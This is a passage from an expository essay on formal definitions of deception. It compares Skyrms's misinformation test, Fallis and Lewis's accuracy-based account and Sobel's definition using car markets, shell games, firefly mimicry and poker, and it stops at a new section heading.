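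People also judge some of these methods to be more deceptive than others. In a pilot survey, 201 participants rated how deceptive each message was on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the direct lie highest, followed by feigned ignorance, the partial truth, silence and finally the plain truth. In the experimenters' theoretical model, all four alternatives to the truth are equally deceptive because each sender could have revealed the colour. The participants evidently also considered something else, perhaps whether the message was false or how strongly it pointed to the wrong colour.

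How much a silent sender deceives a rational receiver depends on what the other senders do. If every sender who saw blue admitted it, silence would come only from the six hidden segments, and the receiver would put the chance of red at 5/6. If every sender who saw blue kept quiet, silence could come from 14 segments, five of them red, and he would put the chance at 5/14, or 36 per cent, down from 55 per cent before the message. In that second case, if the segment is blue, silence brings him closer to the truth. Real receivers mostly didn't reason like this, and took messages at face value.

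### Making someone less sure

Chisholm and Feehan mentioned that deception has degrees, depending on how strongly the victim comes to believe the falsehood. According to Krauss, the philosophers Julia Staffel and Don Fallis later went further, arguing that raising someone's confidence in a falsehood is enough for deception, even if the person doesn't outright believe it.

Suppose a buyer is 95 per cent confident that a car has been in a crash, and he is right. The seller falsely says she has never heard of any crash, and his confidence drops to 60 per cent. If belief requires 90 per cent confidence, he has lost a true belief and hasn't gained a false one. Chisholm and Feehan would call this negative deception. Carson's and Mahon's definitions don't cover it, at least as far as the crash is concerned. Staffel and Fallis would say she deceived him, because his confidence that there was no crash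 rose from 5 to 40 per cent.

On Staffel and Fallis's view, removing a true belief counts as deception because any confidence a person loses in the truth has to go to something false, as with Pietro and his lottery ticket. Preventing a true belief doesn't count, because someone who never sees the report of the earthquake stays as confident as he was before. Their view therefore gives a reason to accept only the first of these two kinds of what Chisholm and Feehan call negative deception.

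But it needs some restriction. A man who forgets which floor he parked on becomes more confident in every wrong answer. If a friend distracted him to make him forget, it would be odd to say she had deceived him about where the car was. Mahon's requirement that the deceiver bring about evidence would exclude this case but still count the seller's remark about the crash as deception.

Krauss builds a similar idea into the definition of lying. He proposes that a speaker lies only if she expects her statement to leave a trusting hearer's confidence further from the truth than it was, judged by her own view of the facts. Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, raises three cases against him:

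- The speaker is certain that something is false, and the hearer is already certain that it is true. She tells him it is true. This looks like a lie, but she can't expect to make him any more wrong than he is.
- The hearer is instead 90 per cent confident of the falsehood, and she expects to raise that slightly. Now she meets Krauss's condition, although she is being exactly as dishonest as before.
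- Speaker and hearer are both 80 per cent confident of something, and she knows this. She says it sincerely, expecting his confidence to go up a little. Since she thinks 80 per cent is the right level, she expects to leave him worse off, and so she is open to the same blame as a liar.

Benton is writing about lying, but the first case matters just as much for deception. A hearer who is certain of a falsehood can't move any further from the truth, but a lie may keep him believing it. Chisholm and Feehan can count that as deception if he would otherwise have found out, whereas a test based only on changes in his confidence would miss it. The third case shows the opposite risk of counting too much as deception, since a small push past the right level of confidence is a normal result of honest conversation.

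### Falsehoods that bring people closer to the truth

A false statement can also improve someone's beliefs. Krauss considers a speaker who is 60 per cent confident of a claim and is talking to a man who is 90 per cent confident of it. She has good reason to think that the kind of evidence he has will keep his confidence from falling much below 60 per cent, even if she contradicts him. So she tells him the claim is false, to bring his confidence down to the level she thinks is right. Krauss says the speaker doesn't intend to deceive him, because she is trying to make him more accurate. That seems right about the claim itself. But he will also think that she disbelieves the claim, and she doesn't, so she has deceived him about her own opinion.

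For example, a man believes that there is an invisible dragon in his garage. His neighbour tells him a made-up story that dragons can't stand the smell of motor oil. The man believes it, remembers the puddle of oil under his car and stops believing in the dragon.

If the only question is whether there is a dragon in the garage, the man has gone from a false belief to a true one, so by a test based on accuracy the neighbour has not deceived him. Now suppose we also ask whether dragons avoid motor oil, and treat the neighbour's claim that they do as plainly false, as it would be if it were about mice. Suppose too that the man was at first 90 per cent sure of the dragon and 10 per cent inclined to think that dragons avoid oil, and saw no connection between the two. He initially gave the true combination, no dragon and no aversion to oil, a probability of 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent. After hearing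 the story he is certain that dragons avoid oil, so he gives that combination a probability of 0, and by the strict test the neighbour has deceived him completely.

Whether a message passes an accuracy test depends on which facts make up the state, so anyone applying the test must first specify what the beliefs are about. One could weigh the two questions by importance, and the man presumably cares more about the dragon than about the habits of dragons in general. But he could still reasonably object to being told a made-up story, and want his neighbour never to lie to him, even for his own good. Testing the accuracy of his final beliefs about the garage doesn't account for that objection.

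Pruss (2023), in *Defining deceit*, considers the opposite kind of case, in which people lead others to false conclusions but don't seem to deceive them. A student believes something that her teacher thinks is false. He asks questions that lead her to its natural conclusion, which he also thinks is false. He has deliberately brought her to a new false belief, but he is only helping her follow her own premises and has no need to hide that he disagrees. Pruss suggests that deceit requires something underhanded, a hiding or masking of the truth, but admits not knowing exactly what underhandedness is.

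If that is right, judging deception by accuracy alone gives the wrong answer about both the teacher and the neighbour. The teacher would count as deceptive because he leaves his student with one more false belief, even though he is open about it, while the neighbour would not, because his trick leaves the man better informed about his garage.

In Pruss's other example, Alice is convinced that Bob is to blame for some terrible act. You know that he never did it, but also that she won't believe that. So you show her that her evidence supports at most the conclusion that he did it innocently, and you hope she will accept this, although it is false too. You haven't misrepresented the evidence, and Pruss doesn't think you have deceived her. If she was certain throughout that Bob did it, the probability she gives to the truth was 0 before and after you spoke, so measuring only that probability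 would show no change.

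## Whether a signal moves beliefs away from the truth

The tests considered so far mostly concern the receiver's final beliefs. Another approach is to say that a signal misleads someone if it moves his probabilities further from the truth.

This test works well in the car market. When a rational buyer hears "sound", his probability that the car is sound rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In the market with 20 sound cars and 80 faulty ones, it rises from 1/5 to 1/3. In both markets, the word moves his belief towards the truth if the seller is honest and away from it if she is lying, whereas no single cut-off for inaccuracy separates honest sellers from liars in both.

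### Skyrms's definition

Brian Skyrms developed the best-known version of this approach. He wanted a theory of signalling that covers animals and even bacteria, so it couldn't rely on beliefs or intentions. In an early draft of his book *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities of the states. The finished book (2010) applies the same idea to deception. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender systematically sends misinformation and benefits from it at the receiver's expense.

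Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, write this out as three conditions. They measure the information that a signal m carries about a state θ as

I(m, θ) = log₂ [μ(θ | m) ÷ P(θ)].

This is positive if the signal raises the probability of θ, negative if it lowers it and zero if it makes no difference. Sending m when the true state is θ is then deceptive if:

1. I(m, θ) is negative, or I(m, θ′) is positive for some false state θ′
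2. the sender gets more from the receiver's response to m than she would have got if he had known the truth
3. the receiver gets less from his response to m than he would have got if he had known the truth.

The sending also has to be systematic, so a chance error doesn't count. Skyrms did not think it mattered much whether the definition included the receiver's loss. The requirement that the sender benefit affects the verdicts more. The liar in the original car market meets the first and third conditions but not the second, the sender's benefit, because the fines cancel out her $6,000 and leave her with exactly what an informed buyer would have paid. Under the full definition, she has misled her buyer but not deceived him.

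Under the first condition, a signal carries misinformation exactly when it raises the probability of some false state, because any probability that the true state loses has to go to a false one. With only two states, this can happen only if the true state becomes less probable, but with three or more, a false state can become more probable even when the true state does too.

### The empty cup

In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis (2019) agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits the sender. But they argue that his test counts some signals as misinformation even though they don't mislead anyone.

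Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you turn one over. You turn over the third cup and find it empty, so your probabilities for the three cups go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the ball is under the second cup, your probability for a false state, that it is under the first cup, has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. By Skyrms's test you have received misinformation, even though you have only correctly ruled out the third cup.

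The same thing happens whenever there are at least three states and a signal eliminates a false one, because that state's probability has to go to the remaining states, at least one of which is also false. The friend who truthfully narrows the lottery down to twenty tickets fails the test, since she raises your probability for each of nineteen losing tickets from 0.1 to 5 per cent. So does the seller who tells a credulous buyer that the engine is good when the car has bad brakes, since the buyer's probability that the car is sound rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Some people will welcome the verdict on the seller, but the friend fails the test for the same reason.

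Fallis and Lewis also show that two pieces of misinformation, in Skyrms's sense, can add up to a clear improvement. Suppose the first of three states is true:

- One piece of evidence moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This is misinformation, because the second state has gained.
- Another moves them from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). This is misinformation too, because the third state has gained.

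Together, the two steps raise the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 1/2 and lower that of each false state from 1/3 to 1/4, so the whole change passes the test. Two pieces of evidence can sometimes each mislead on their own but help in combination, usually because the second stops being misleading once you have the first. Here the second piece fails the test even after you have the first. Evidence that took you from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) straight back to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) would also fail, so moving away from the starting beliefs and moving back to them both count as misinformation.

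### Measuring inaccuracy

Fallis and Lewis's remedy is to judge the probabilities as a whole. A signal is misleading if and only if it makes them less accurate overall, even if some false state has become less likely. This requires a measure of inaccuracy that, unlike Sobel's three-way classification, grades beliefs between the extremes.

The Brier score is one such measure. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, define it as the sum of the squared differences between a person's probabilities and the truth values, where the true state has the value 1 and every false state has the value 0. A perfect belief scores 0, and certainty of a falsehood scores 2. For the prior in the shell game, with the ball under the second cup, the score is

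(1/3 − 0)² + (1/3 − 1)² + (1/3 − 0)² = 1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 0.67.

The logarithmic measure uses only the probability of the true state and is minus the logarithm of that probability, in bits if the base is 2. Like Lewis and colleagues' Brier score, it is 0 for a perfect belief, but it grows without limit as the probability of the true state approaches 0. Fallis and Lewis point out that Skyrms already uses a closely related measure for the amount of information in a signal. If he had used it for misinformation too, his test would have been that a signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state, and the empty cup would have passed.

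Here are both measures for three sets of probabilities, when the second state is true. Higher numbers mean less accurate beliefs.

| Probabilities | Brier score | Logarithmic measure |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the prior | 0.67 | 1.58 bits |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| (7/9, 2/9, 0) | 1.21 | 2.17 bits |

A signal that eliminates the third state and leaves the other two equally likely is an improvement by either measure. If it also shifts most of the probability to the first state, the receiver ends up worse off than before. The two steps that were a problem for Skyrms's test now both count as improvements, with Brier scores falling from 0.67 to 0.56 to 0.38.

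Philosophers disagree about which measure of accuracy is right, so Fallis and Lewis give an argument about (7/9, 2/9, 0) that doesn't depend on choosing one. They compare it with (2/3, 1/3, 0), which gives the true state the same probability as the prior but puts all the rest on one false state instead of spreading it evenly. By some measures, how the rest is spread makes no difference, and by others an even spread is more accurate, so (2/3, 1/3, 0) is no better than the prior. (7/9, 2/9, 0) is clearly worse than (2/3, 1/3, 0), because the probability of the true state falls from 1/3 to 2/9 and that of a false state rises from 2/3 to 7/9. It is therefore also worse than the prior.

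### One game and two ways of signalling

These probabilities come from a game in Skyrms's book, which Fallis and Lewis illustrate with an imaginary species. A third of the females live on land, a third are amphibious and a third live only in water. A female signals to a male, who can't otherwise tell which kind she is, and he decides where they mate. The table gives their payoffs, hers first.

| Female | On dry land | In the water | On the beach |
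|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Aquatic females want the water, and so does the male. The other females want the beach, which is only the male's second choice. If he knew that a female lived on land, he would take her to dry land, and her payoff would be 2 instead of 10. So land and amphibious females have a reason to hide which type they are.

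They can do this by being vague. Suppose both send the same signal, in effect "I am land or amphibious", while aquatic females send a different one. After the vague signal, the male assigns probability 1/2 to land, 1/2 to amphibious and 0 to aquatic. Dry land and the water would each bring him 5 on average and the beach 8, so he chooses the beach.

They can also mix their signals. A land female says "land" with probability 7/9 and "amphibious" with probability 2/9, and an amphibious female does the reverse. On hearing "land", the male's probabilities are (7/9, 2/9, 0). Dry land would bring him 7.8 on average, just less than the 8 he gets at the beach, so he again chooses the beach. The same reasoning applies to "amphibious", with water in place of dry land. Both ways of signalling are equilibria, because every female gets 10, the most she can, and the male does as well as he can with what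 he knows.

The verdicts on the signals are as follows. The prior has a Brier score of 0.67 whichever state is true.

| Way of signalling | Signal | Male's probability for her true kind | Skyrms's test | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Land or amphibious female says "land or amphibious" | 1/2 | misinformation | 0.50, more accurate |
| Mixed | Land or amphibious female names her own kind | 7/9 | no misinformation | 0.10, more accurate |
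| Mixed | Land or amphibious female names the other kind | 2/9 | misinformation | 1.21, less accurate |
| Either | Aquatic female says "aquatic" | 1 | no misinformation | 0, more accurate |

The logarithmic measure gives the same verdicts as the Brier score, so the disagreement with Skyrms is only about the vague signal. That disagreement matters because Skyrms used a variant of this game to argue against Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible. In the variant, every signal eliminates one false state and so raises the probability of another, which makes every signal misinformation by his test. If eliminating false states doesn't mislead anyone, the variant contains no deception and his argument against Kant fails.

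Skyrms calls the vague signal a half-truth. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, answers that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth". The female has said something true but less specific than what she knows. His answer seems right as far as the male's beliefs go. The male knows more after the vague signal than he did before, and could complain only that she didn't tell him more.

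When an amphibious female says "land", Fallis and Lewis count it as deception. The signal misleads the male, and they argue that this is no accident, since the signal belongs to an equilibrium in which she always gets her best payoff. This is a generous reading of benefit, because the signal makes his beliefs less accurate without changing what he does. He would have taken her to the beach whichever of the two words she used.

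Martínez (2019), in *Deception as Cooperation*, warns against reading exploitation into such cases. The same game has an equilibrium that favours the male, in which land females identify themselves, the other two kinds share a signal, and he responds to the shared signal by choosing the water. He gets 10 every time, and the females average 4.7. Martínez argues that if the females manipulate the male in the vague equilibrium, he manipulates them in this one. Martínez also constructs an arrangement exactly halfway between the two, with average payoffs of 7.3 for the females and 9.3 for the male, though it isn't an equilibrium. Under it, amphibious females sometimes send a signal that leaves the male with probabilities of (0.7, 0.3, 0). These are less accurate than the prior by the Brier score, the logarithmic measure and a third standard measure, the spherical rule. So an arrangement can be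 even-handed and still include signals that move someone away from the truth.

### The firefly that copies a mating flash

*A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (Krstić, 2023) describes how male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly over a meadow, and how a female on the ground who wants to mate flashes back. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, copy the reply. The male comes down expecting a mate, and the *Photuris* female eats him. Skyrms thought this was obviously deception, and most biologists would agree.

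The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives a numerical example. Before he sees a flash, a male assigns probability 1/3 to a mate being in the area, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to nothing of interest. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes him certain that there is a mate. Then a predator starts to copy the mates' flash. When she flashes, his probability for a predator, which is the truth, falls from 1/6 to 0, so by any measure she has misled him.

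But a population that keeps losing males to predators may adjust. Suppose every predator now flashes just as mates do, and males respond as if they knew this. A flash rules out "nothing" and leaves the other two states in the same proportion, two to one, so the male's probabilities become 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. If a predator sent the flash, the probability he assigns to the truth has doubled. His Brier score falls from 1.06 to 0.89, and the logarithmic measure falls from 2.58 bits to 1.58.

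This case is like the empty cup. The flash shows the male that something is there but doesn't help him decide what it is, and approaching may still be worth the risk. Under Skyrms's test, the flash is misinformation because it raises the probability of a mate, but Fallis and Lewis have rejected that test. They therefore accept that once males have adjusted, the predator's flash neither misleads nor deceives them, although they admit that it seems deceptive. They consider the predator sneaky but don't think all sneaky behaviour is deception.

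Fallis and Lewis consider two solutions. The first is to loosen the account of misleading signals, but that would bring back the absurd verdict on the shell game. The second is to count keeping someone ignorant as deception, as Chisholm and Feehan did, but Fallis and Lewis agree with Carson and Mahon that this is not deception.

### Reasons not to accept the conclusion

The firefly result depends on how common predators are. Suppose a male finds a mate in 45 areas out of 100, a predator in five and nothing in 50. After a flash he is 90 per cent confident of a mate and 10 per cent confident of a predator. If it is a predator, the probability he gives to the truth has doubled, as before, and the logarithmic measure has fallen by one bit. But his Brier score has risen from 1.36 to 1.62. By that score the flash has misled him, because his greater confidence in a mate raises the score by more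 than ruling out an empty area lowers it.

Fallis and Lewis would blame the Brier score. According to Park's *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, they argue that ruling out a falsehood always improves a person's beliefs if it doesn't favour any of the remaining possibilities over the truth, and that a measure that sometimes gives the opposite result can't be a good one. Park thinks this conclusion is too hasty. *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* objects more specifically that their argument doesn't account for some false hypotheses being closer to the truth than others.

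A reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* shows why that might matter. Someone is searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west, and meets a witness who knows where it is. Two-thirds of witnesses are helpful and tell the truth. The rest are hostile and point in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The searcher's probability for south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, so he heads south, away from the object. But his probability for north also rises, from 1/4 to 1/3, because he allows for the chance that the witness is hostile.

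The witness reduced the inaccuracy of the searcher's beliefs from 2 bits to 1.58 by the logarithmic measure, but increased it from 0.75 to 0.89 by the Brier score. It seems very clear that she misled him. Her statement eliminated two false states, east and west, but either would have been a less serious mistake than south. Fallis and Lewis's principle about elimination doesn't apply here because, unlike in the shell game, the probabilities of north and south did not rise in the same proportion. But the case does show that a signal can mislead someone even if it raises the probability they give to the truth.

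Another comment on the essay suggests that the result depends on which question the receiver is asking. Suppose 49 per cent of people are good, 49 per cent are evil but truthful, and 2 per cent are evil liars. You ask a stranger whether he is good, and he says yes. If he is an evil liar, his answer has raised your probability that he is one from 2 to 4 per cent. But if you only want to know whether he is good or evil, his answer has lowered your probability that he is evil from 51 to 4 per cent, as he intended.

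The firefly's flash also moves beliefs both towards and away from the truth. It raises the male's probability that a predator is present from 1/6 to 1/3, which is more accurate, but it also raises his probability that a mate is present from 1/3 to 2/3, which is less accurate. Skyrms's test in effect treats each state as a yes-or-no question and finds misinformation if the answer to any of them has become less accurate, so the empty cup counts as misinformation too. Someone who wants to count the flash but not the cup has to explain why one question matters more than the others. The male's interest in mating is a plausible reason, since he comes down in the hope of finding a mate. In the shell game, no cup matters more than the others unless you have bet on one.

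Godfrey-Smith instead separates the cases by what keeps a signal in use. Male fireflies respond to the flash because it often comes from mates. If predators sent it much more often, males would stop responding, so the predator exploits a practice that her own behaviour tends to undermine. The vague females in Skyrms's game aren't exploiting anything, since their signals sustain the practice as much as anyone's. This account explains what is wrong with the predator's flash without claiming that it makes the male's beliefs less accurate.

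But Fallis and Lewis show that, in the mixed way of signalling, the misleading signal is not the one that would undermine the practice if it became common. If amphibious females always said "land", males who heard it would still choose the beach, so this misleading signal would not undermine the practice. If they said "amphibious" more than eight-ninths of the time, males who heard it would switch to the water, so that signal would undermine the practice even though it moves males towards the truth.

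Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, distinguish what a signal means from the information it carries. If a firefly's flash meant "receptive mate or hungry predator", it could never be false. By the same reasoning, a used car seller's "mechanically sound" would mean only that the car is the kind that sellers call sound, and nobody could say anything false in a market where lying was common. Skyrms and Barrett propose to take a signal's meaning from situations in which the sender and receiver want the same thing. When a female *Photinus* flashes, both she and the male gain if he comes. In those situations the flash goes with a receptive mate, so it means "receptive mate" even when a predator sends it. Their proposal assigns no meaning to a signal that is never sent in such situations.

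This is persuasive about what the flash means, but it doesn't settle whether the male is misled. In Sobel's terms, it shows that the predator has done something like lying, and a lie can fail to deceive. An executive quoted in the essay on lying asks, "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?" Skyrms and Barrett can rightly answer that it is. To show that it also deceives, they would need to connect the false meaning to something false in the receiver.

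Artiga and Paternotte (2023) make that connection in *Deception as Mimicry*. They argue that the predator's flash functions to put the male in the same internal state as a real mate's flash would, and that this state represents a mate, so it is false when no mate is there, however often males have met predators before. They treat the vague signal differently because its purpose is to hide part of the truth. Their account gives the expected verdict in both cases, but only if the male's internal state represents "mate" and not "mate or predator". Which of these it represents depends on how the male's mind works, and a model that contains only signals, probabilities and payoffs doesn't include that information.

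Fallis and Lewis have since changed their minds. In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they still hold that a male who has adjusted learns only something true, that he is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. But they now treat mimicry as a prototypical example of deception, and offer a new account of what signals mean in order to explain how the mimic misleads him.

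## Whether another message would have left the receiver closer to the truth

A seller who calls her faulty car "sound" could have left the buyer better informed by calling it faulty, whereas no other message from the honest seller of a sound car would have informed him better. A test that compares the buyer's belief with a fixed cut-off, or with what he believed beforehand, does not account for this difference. Under Sobel's own definition, a message deceives if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver closer to the truth.

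### The definition

Let θ be the true state, and write μ(· | m) for the receiver's whole set of probabilities after message m. Then m is deceptive in state θ if the sender has another message n, with μ(θ | n) above 0, such that

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ.

Here p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of probabilities that gives θ a probability of 0. Someone who held ρ would be certain that the truth was false. The belief after m is a mixture of the belief after n and ρ, and the lower p is, the more weight ρ has. If p is 0, the receiver has ruled out the truth.

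Sobel includes the condition that n must leave the truth possible because of receivers whom nobody can convince. If a buyer would rule out a fault whatever he heard, Sobel doesn't want to call any message to him deceptive.

Since ρ assigns no probability to the truth, p must equal μ(θ | m) ÷ μ(θ | n). To apply the definition, one multiplies each probability after n by p and subtracts the result from the corresponding probability after m. If the beliefs after m and n differ and no remainder is negative, m is deceptive.

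One can also state the definition in terms of odds. Against every false state, the truth must do no better under m than under n, and against at least one false state it must do worse. In symbols, for every false state θ′,

μ(θ | m) μ(θ′ | n) ≤ μ(θ | n) μ(θ′ | m),

and the inequality is strict for at least one of them. Sobel's summary of this result asks for worse odds against every false state, but his proof needs only one. Suppose a car has bad brakes. After n, a buyer gives probabilities of (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) to its being sound, having bad brakes and having a bad engine. After m, they are (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The odds on bad brakes against a bad engine are two to one either way, but the odds on bad brakes against a sound car have worsened from two to one to two to three. So m is deceptive, with p = 2/3 and all the error on "sound".

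### Verdicts on earlier cases

In the market with fifty sound and fifty faulty cars, a rational buyer who hears "sound" gives probabilities of (2/3, 1/3) to sound and faulty. If the car is faulty, the seller could have said "faulty" and left him with (0, 1). Then p is 1/3, and the error consists of certainty that the car is sound:

(2/3, 1/3) = 1/3 × (0, 1) + 2/3 × (1, 0).

A seller who calls her faulty car sound has deceived the buyer, because calling it faulty would have left him closer to the truth. A seller who calls her sound car sound hasn't deceived him, because calling it faulty, her only alternative, would have made him rule out the truth. A seller who calls her faulty car faulty hasn't deceived him either, because his belief is already accurate. The definition therefore picks out the 25 liars, and it still does when buyers are credulous (p = 0).

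This test works equally well in the variations that were a problem for cut-offs. With 20 sound cars and 80 faulty ones, the honest seller's buyer is two-thirds confident that the sound car is faulty, but no other message from the seller would have left the buyer closer to the truth. If only five sellers lie, each of them deceives her buyer, and a sixth liar doesn't change that.

The seller who said "the engine is good" about a car with bad brakes now counts as a deceiver too. Her credulous buyer gives probability 1/2 to the car being sound, 1/2 to it having bad brakes, and 0 to it having a bad engine. If she had told him about the brakes, he would have been certain that they were bad. His actual belief is an equal mixture of that certainty and certainty that the car is sound.

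The mating game that Fallis and Lewis took from Skyrms has a third set of probabilities to compare. When a female says "land", the male's probabilities for land, amphibious and aquatic are (7/9, 2/9, 0), and when she says "amphibious" they are (2/9, 7/9, 0). Suppose she is amphibious, so the second state is true, and she says "land". Then p = 2/9 ÷ 7/9 = 2/7. Taking 2/7 of the better belief away from the worse one leaves (5/7, 0, 0), so the error is entirely on the first state:

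(7/9, 2/9, 0) = 2/7 × (2/9, 7/9, 0) + 5/7 × (1, 0, 0).

Fallis and Lewis reach the same verdict by comparing her signal with the prior, but they had to argue for a way to measure inaccuracy. Sobel's definition doesn't require such a measure, which helps with the hostile witness who says "south" when the object is in the north, a case on which the logarithmic measure and the Brier score disagree. By Sobel's definition she deceived him, because if she had said "north", his probability for north would have been 2/3 instead of 1/3, with the rest on south in either case.

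Sobel's definition gives a less satisfying result for the firefly. Before males adjust, the predator's flash counts as deceptive because it makes a male rule her out, when he would still think she might be there if she stayed dark. Once every predator flashes and males know it, they infer from a dark meadow that nobody is there. Nothing the predator can do would then make a male more suspicious of her than her flash does, so she no longer counts as deceiving him. Anyone who thought Fallis and Lewis were wrong about this case will think Sobel is wrong about it too.

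The verdict can also depend on how the states are divided. Suppose a population contains good people, truthful evil people and a few evil liars. You ask an evil liar whether he is good, and he says yes. If the only states are "good" and "evil", he has deceived you, because "no" would have led you to the correct belief. If "evil liar" is a separate state, he hasn't, because "no" would have convinced you that he was evil but truthful.

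### Strong deception

Sobel also has a stricter notion. A message m is strongly deceptive if some n produces a different belief such that

μ(· | n) = p μ(· | m) + (1 − p) I,

where I is certainty of the truth and p is again at least 0 and less than 1. Now the better belief is the mixture: it is what the receiver would have if one took his belief after m and added some truth. If one pictures beliefs as points, the belief after n lies on the straight line from the belief after m to the truth. It follows that m makes every false state more probable than n does, and in the same proportion.

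With two states, all beliefs lie on one line, so every deceptive message is strongly deceptive. With three or more states, three beliefs rarely lie on one line, and Sobel calls strong deception unusual. In the example with the bad brakes, m raised the probability of a sound car and lowered that of a bad engine, so it was deceptive but not strongly deceptive.

An important exception is when n would make the receiver certain of the truth. Then p can be 0, and the belief after n is on the line wherever the line starts, so any message that leaves him less than certain is strongly deceptive. The remark about the good engine is an example.

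### Avoiding deception

The sender can avoid deceiving in every state. If m is deceptive, some other message n gives the truth a higher probability, because μ(θ | m) is only a fraction p of μ(θ | n). So a message that gives the truth the highest probability is not deceptive, and the sender can choose it. This argument assumes a finite number of messages, since with infinitely many there might always be a better one, but Sobel notes that the result also holds under mild conditions in continuous models.

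Other definitions of deception don't guarantee this. Bertomeu and Cheynel measure it by the gap between what the audience comes to expect and what the sender expects. By that measure, the honest seller of the sound car deceives her buyer somewhat, since she knows the car is sound and he gives that a probability of only 2/3. She has just two words to choose from, and neither would make his expectation match hers. The problem doesn't arise in Bertomeu and Cheynel's own model, where a manager can report any number and a higher report always raises what investors expect, so some report would always leave them with exactly the manager's expectation.

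The definition of deception also matters to people who don't want to deceive anyone. The economists Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo designed a game to detect an aversion to deceiving others, as distinct from an aversion to lying, and found strong support for it in the laboratory. They describe deceiving as inducing inaccurate beliefs. Taken literally, that description would leave a seller who hates to deceive with no way to satisfy her conscience, even by telling the whole truth.

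Nobody can deceive a receiver who ignores messages. If his belief is the same after every message, the formula holds only if p is 1, which the definition excludes. Deception is also impossible in a separating equilibrium, because the receiver always ends up certain of the truth. This is so even if every message is a lie, as with the referees who all inflate marks by ten points.

### Poker

Sobel argues that deception can happen in equilibrium. The car market is an example, because its buyers are deceived even though they know how often sellers lie and update correctly. Poker shows why such deception can last.

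In a very simple version, two players each put $1 in the pot. The first looks at her hand, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. The second has a middling hand, which beats a weak one and loses to a strong one. The first player can check, and they compare hands at once, or she can bet another $1. If she bets, the second player can fold and lose his $1, or call, matching her bet and comparing hands.

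In equilibrium, she always bets on a strong hand and bets on a weak one a third of the time, and he calls two-thirds of her bets. Neither can gain by changing strategy. After a bet, he gives probability 3/4 to a strong hand, so calling wins him $2 a quarter of the time and loses him $2 otherwise. That is an average loss of $1, the same as if he folds. When she holds a weak hand, checking loses her $1. Betting wins her $1 when he folds and loses her $2 when he calls, so she also loses $1 on average. On a strong hand, she earns more by betting than by checking.

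When she bets on a weak hand, her opponent thinks there is a 1/4 probability that it is weak. If she had checked, he would have been certain that it was weak. So she has deceived him, and p is 1/4. When she bets on a strong hand, she doesn't deceive him, because checking would have convinced him that her hand was weak.

The poker player's opponent knows exactly how often she bluffs, but he can't stop her. If he always folded, she would bet on every weak hand, and if he always called, she would stop bluffing and he would then do better to fold. Fallis and Lewis likewise assume that a poker player can deceive a victim who knows what she is doing. Her bluff is not a lie, because a bet has no accepted meaning that could be false. Sobel says that in games like this one, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an informed player who randomizes in equilibrium typically deceives her opponent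 some of the time.

A receiver can protect himself by ignoring the sender, but he then misses true messages too. A car buyer who stopped listening to sellers, for example, would no longer learn about the 25 faulty cars whose sellers admit the faults.

Even true statements can deceive a rational listener. Sobel recalls his earlier model in which a sender with opposed interests tells the truth to win trust that she can exploit later. Suppose half of all advisers are enemies. Friends always tell the truth about small matters that the listener can check, and enemies do so half the time. When an adviser's advice proves true, the probability that she is a friend rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If she is an enemy, her true advice has deceived the listener about whether she is a friend, because a lie would have exposed her.

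### The prior as a baseline

One could instead compare the receiver's belief with his prior, as Skyrms does and as Fallis and Lewis do. Sobel objects that, by this standard, a message can count as deceptive even though it has no influence on what the receiver believes, and that in some situations the sender can't avoid deceiving.

A buyer who distrusts all salespeople might start out giving a car a probability of 1/2 of being sound, then lower it to 1/4 once a seller speaks, whatever she says. If the car is sound, anything she says moves him away from the truth. Judged against his prior, she deceives him, but on Sobel's definition she doesn't, because nothing else she could have said would have left him closer to the truth.

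A buyer who used Bayes's rule couldn't react like this, because his probabilities after each message, weighted by how often he hears it, must average to his prior. In the original market he hears "sound" three-quarters of the time and "faulty" the rest, and 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2. So some message always leaves the truth at least as probable as before. Sobel therefore says that unavoidable deception requires out-of-equilibrium behaviour.

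That is right if accuracy means the probability of the truth, but not if it means the Brier score. When mates were nine times as common as predators, a predator's flash made the male firefly's beliefs less accurate, raising his Brier score from 1.36 to 1.62. Staying dark would have raised it to 2, because he would have felt certain that nothing was there. So she misleads him whatever she does, even though he updates perfectly. This makes Sobel's second objection stronger than he presents it.

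Comparing the receiver's beliefs with the prior still has some merit. It fits the natural complaint that one would have been better off not listening, and it doesn't require a list of everything the sender might have said. It also allows some verdicts that Sobel's way of ranking beliefs does not. Suppose an amphibious female in the mating game could only say "land" or send nothing, and the male kept his prior of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) if she sent nothing. Fallis and Lewis would still say that "land" misled him, because (7/9, 2/9, 0) is less accurate overall than the prior. Under Sobel's definition it wouldn't be deception, because "land" raises the odds of the true state relative to the aquatic state.

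### Partial disclosure

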